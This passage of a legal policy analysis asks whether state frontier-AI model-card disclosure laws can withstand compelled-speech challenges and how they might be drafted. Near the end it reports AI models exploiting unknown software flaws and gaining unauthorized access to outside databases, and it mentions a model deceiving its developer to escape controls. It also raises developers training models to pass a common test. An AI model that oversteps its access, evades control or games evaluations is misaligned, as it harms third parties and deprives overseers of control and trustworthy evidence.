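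Every frontier developer must publish the information in the first three lines. Nobody can sensibly dispute a release date. A challenger could defeat line 1 only with a theory as broad as xAI's, and a judge might well see that result as a reason to reject the theory.

Unlike the "purpose" topics that xAI attacks in AB 2013, the purpose stated in line 2 is only what the product is for, which the company probably already says in its advertising.

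In line 3 the company repeats its own terms of use. None of the frontier laws lists controversial categories as AB 587 does, so a developer that bans "hateful content" can repeat the ban on the card without defining it.

The legal risk is slightly higher at line 4. The result is a measurement, like the emissions figures in *Sanchez*, but the laws require it as part of a summary of "assessments of catastrophic risks", which is an alarming heading for a score. The developer may think that results from an undefended practice network are weak evidence about real companies. It is free to say so in the next sentence, which is a good answer to the claim that the law forces it to mislead people.

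Line 5 is a plain fact again, even if the honest answer would be an embarrassing "none".

Line 6 states a fact and a decision. Anyone with the developer's framework could check whether 7 out of 20 crossed the second threshold, so the statement requires little opinion. The developer also explains why it restricted a feature, but in terms of a rule it wrote itself. The position would change if the state had written the threshold and named it "unacceptable danger", because the developer would have to describe its product in the state's words. New York's new AI office could move in that direction, since it has the power to make rules and may consider additional publication requirements.

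The First Amendment risk rises most sharply at line 7, because that line requires the developer to judge what risk is acceptable. A court following *Sanchez* would probably apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to publish that line.

The laws do not clearly require line 7. They require summaries of the developer's assessments and "the results". If the developer's framework ends each assessment with a conclusion about the overall risk, that conclusion is arguably a result, and omitting it could lead to a penalty. If the framework stops at the thresholds, the card can stop at line 6. The laws therefore give a cautious developer a reason to write a framework that never reaches an overall conclusion, which the legislatures are very unlikely to have wanted.

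An attorney general could announce that overall verdicts are optional. Federal courts accept a narrow reading of a state law only if the text readily allows it, but "results" can easily mean test results rather than overall verdicts. The announcement would be less durable than an amendment because a later attorney general could withdraw it.

The rule against false statements makes line 7 even riskier. If the developer has to publish a verdict and the attorney general later decides it was misleading and unreasonable, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. A state is in a much weaker legal position when it both compels an opinion and penalizes the company for getting it wrong than when it does only one of these.

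### Drafting choices and what they cost

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect disclosures to AI products and how people use them, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The three frontier laws already partly follow this advice. Following it further would make them easier to defend in court, though the public would usually learn less.

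A legislature could ask for facts by replacing "assessments of catastrophic risks" with a list: the name and date of each test, the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts and the score. Lines 4 and 5 of the card would then be mandatory and line 7 clearly voluntary. But a list goes out of date as models improve and old tests become too easy. A developer could also comply by running many tests whose results it expects to look good. The American Enterprise Institute supports mandated transparency partly because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and a detailed list of tests would have some of the same weakness as those rules.

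**Letting developers describe their own methods** is the laws' best protection against the argument that defeated AB 587, but it makes companies hard to compare. One developer's second threshold may be another's fourth, and a careless developer can set thresholds that its models will never cross. California's legislature found that the public needs "standardized" reporting, but SB 53 does little to provide it. A state could require one common test with a technical result, such as the attack on a practice network, and leave the rest to developers. That would make comparison easier at a modest legal risk, though developers might train their models to do well on that test.

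A developer has to publish a model card when it makes a model available to others, which supports treating the card as commercial speech. The stated reasons for the laws give less support. Only one of the 16 findings in SB 53 mentions protecting consumers, and most of the others concern the public, the government or the technology. New York's findings are similar, and the Illinois act has none. A drafter who wants courts to apply the more lenient test for commercial speech should explain how a hospital, a bank or a programmer would use each item on the card.

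But the most dangerous model may be one that a company has not yet offered to anyone. A law that followed this advice strictly would move internal use and unreleased weights from the public framework to confidential reports, which the public could not read.

**Building a record of benefits.** California had studies to support its climate law, and a state defending a model card requirement would want evidence too. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, so California can start looking for cases where a card changed a buyer's choice or exposed an error. Yearly summaries of incidents are also due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

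Collecting evidence takes staff and time, and a legislature that waits for proof may act too late. The evidence may also weaken the case for a disclosure requirement. If legislators find that nobody reads the language list on a model card, an honest record will include that finding, and a challenger will cite it against the law.

All three laws already let developers redact documents, which answers much of the complaint about trade secrets and burdens. But readers have to trust the developer's explanation of what it removed. Illinois lets the auditor see the unredacted documents, while in California and New York perhaps no one outside the company will check. Those states could let an official inspect the originals on request, which would add a little to the burden but make abuse of the redaction rule easier to detect.

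Each law has a severability clause that requires courts to preserve what they can. Each also puts release dates and risk summaries in different paragraphs, which makes it easier to strike down one requirement and keep the other. But the laws cover both test scores and forecasts under the word "results". SB 53 lets a court invalidate one application of a provision and keep the others, so a judge could block penalties for omitting a forecast while still requiring scores. Separate clauses for scores and forecasts would make that outcome more certain.

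A legislature could add a fallback requiring developers to send risk summaries to the state in confidence if a court blocked their publication. Separating the provisions this carefully has a political drawback, because a court may be more willing to strike down the contested parts if it can remove them neatly. The state could end up with a law that mainly requires developers to disclose a model's release date and supported languages.

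### Whether safe facts reveal much about danger

One objection to these choices is that a law requiring disclosure only of facts a court will certainly allow may reveal little about danger. The people who know a model best may be worried by something no test has captured, and a reader would look for that worry in line 7. The narrow definition of an incident has the same defect. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If such a break-in hurts no one and does less than a billion dollars of damage, a developer probably does not have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer to escape its controls.

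This objection is serious, but it overestimates what compelled opinions would add. A developer that must publish an overall verdict will have its lawyers write it, and nearly every verdict will be that the risk is low. Moses argues that companies' own risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important information, and therefore wants more mandatory outside evaluation. A score of 7 out of 20 is harder to soften, and other researchers can compare it with last year's result, try to reproduce it and reach a conclusion the developer would not have published.

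SB 53 depends on outsiders to draw conclusions from the facts that companies publish. The Carnegie paper describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the paper, the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. A published fact can serve that purpose even if the company draws no conclusion from it.

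A state can also get judgments about danger from auditors, its own experts and the developer's employees, without compelling the developer to make any. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These rules protect people who want to speak, so they avoid most of the compelled speech problem, and they cover the kind of concern that a test score misses. The amended RAISE Act contains no such protection, and adding it would create little legal risk for New York.

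The reply works only if the law collects the right facts. A score from a model with its safeguards on is weak evidence of what someone could do after removing them, and a developer that picks its own tests can avoid the most revealing ones. A state can require scores from the unprotected version and reports of break-ins into outside systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under both requirements, the developer would still be reporting facts about its own model. *Trust but Verify* says that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could do much of that by widening the definition of an incident, without asking any developer for a forecast.
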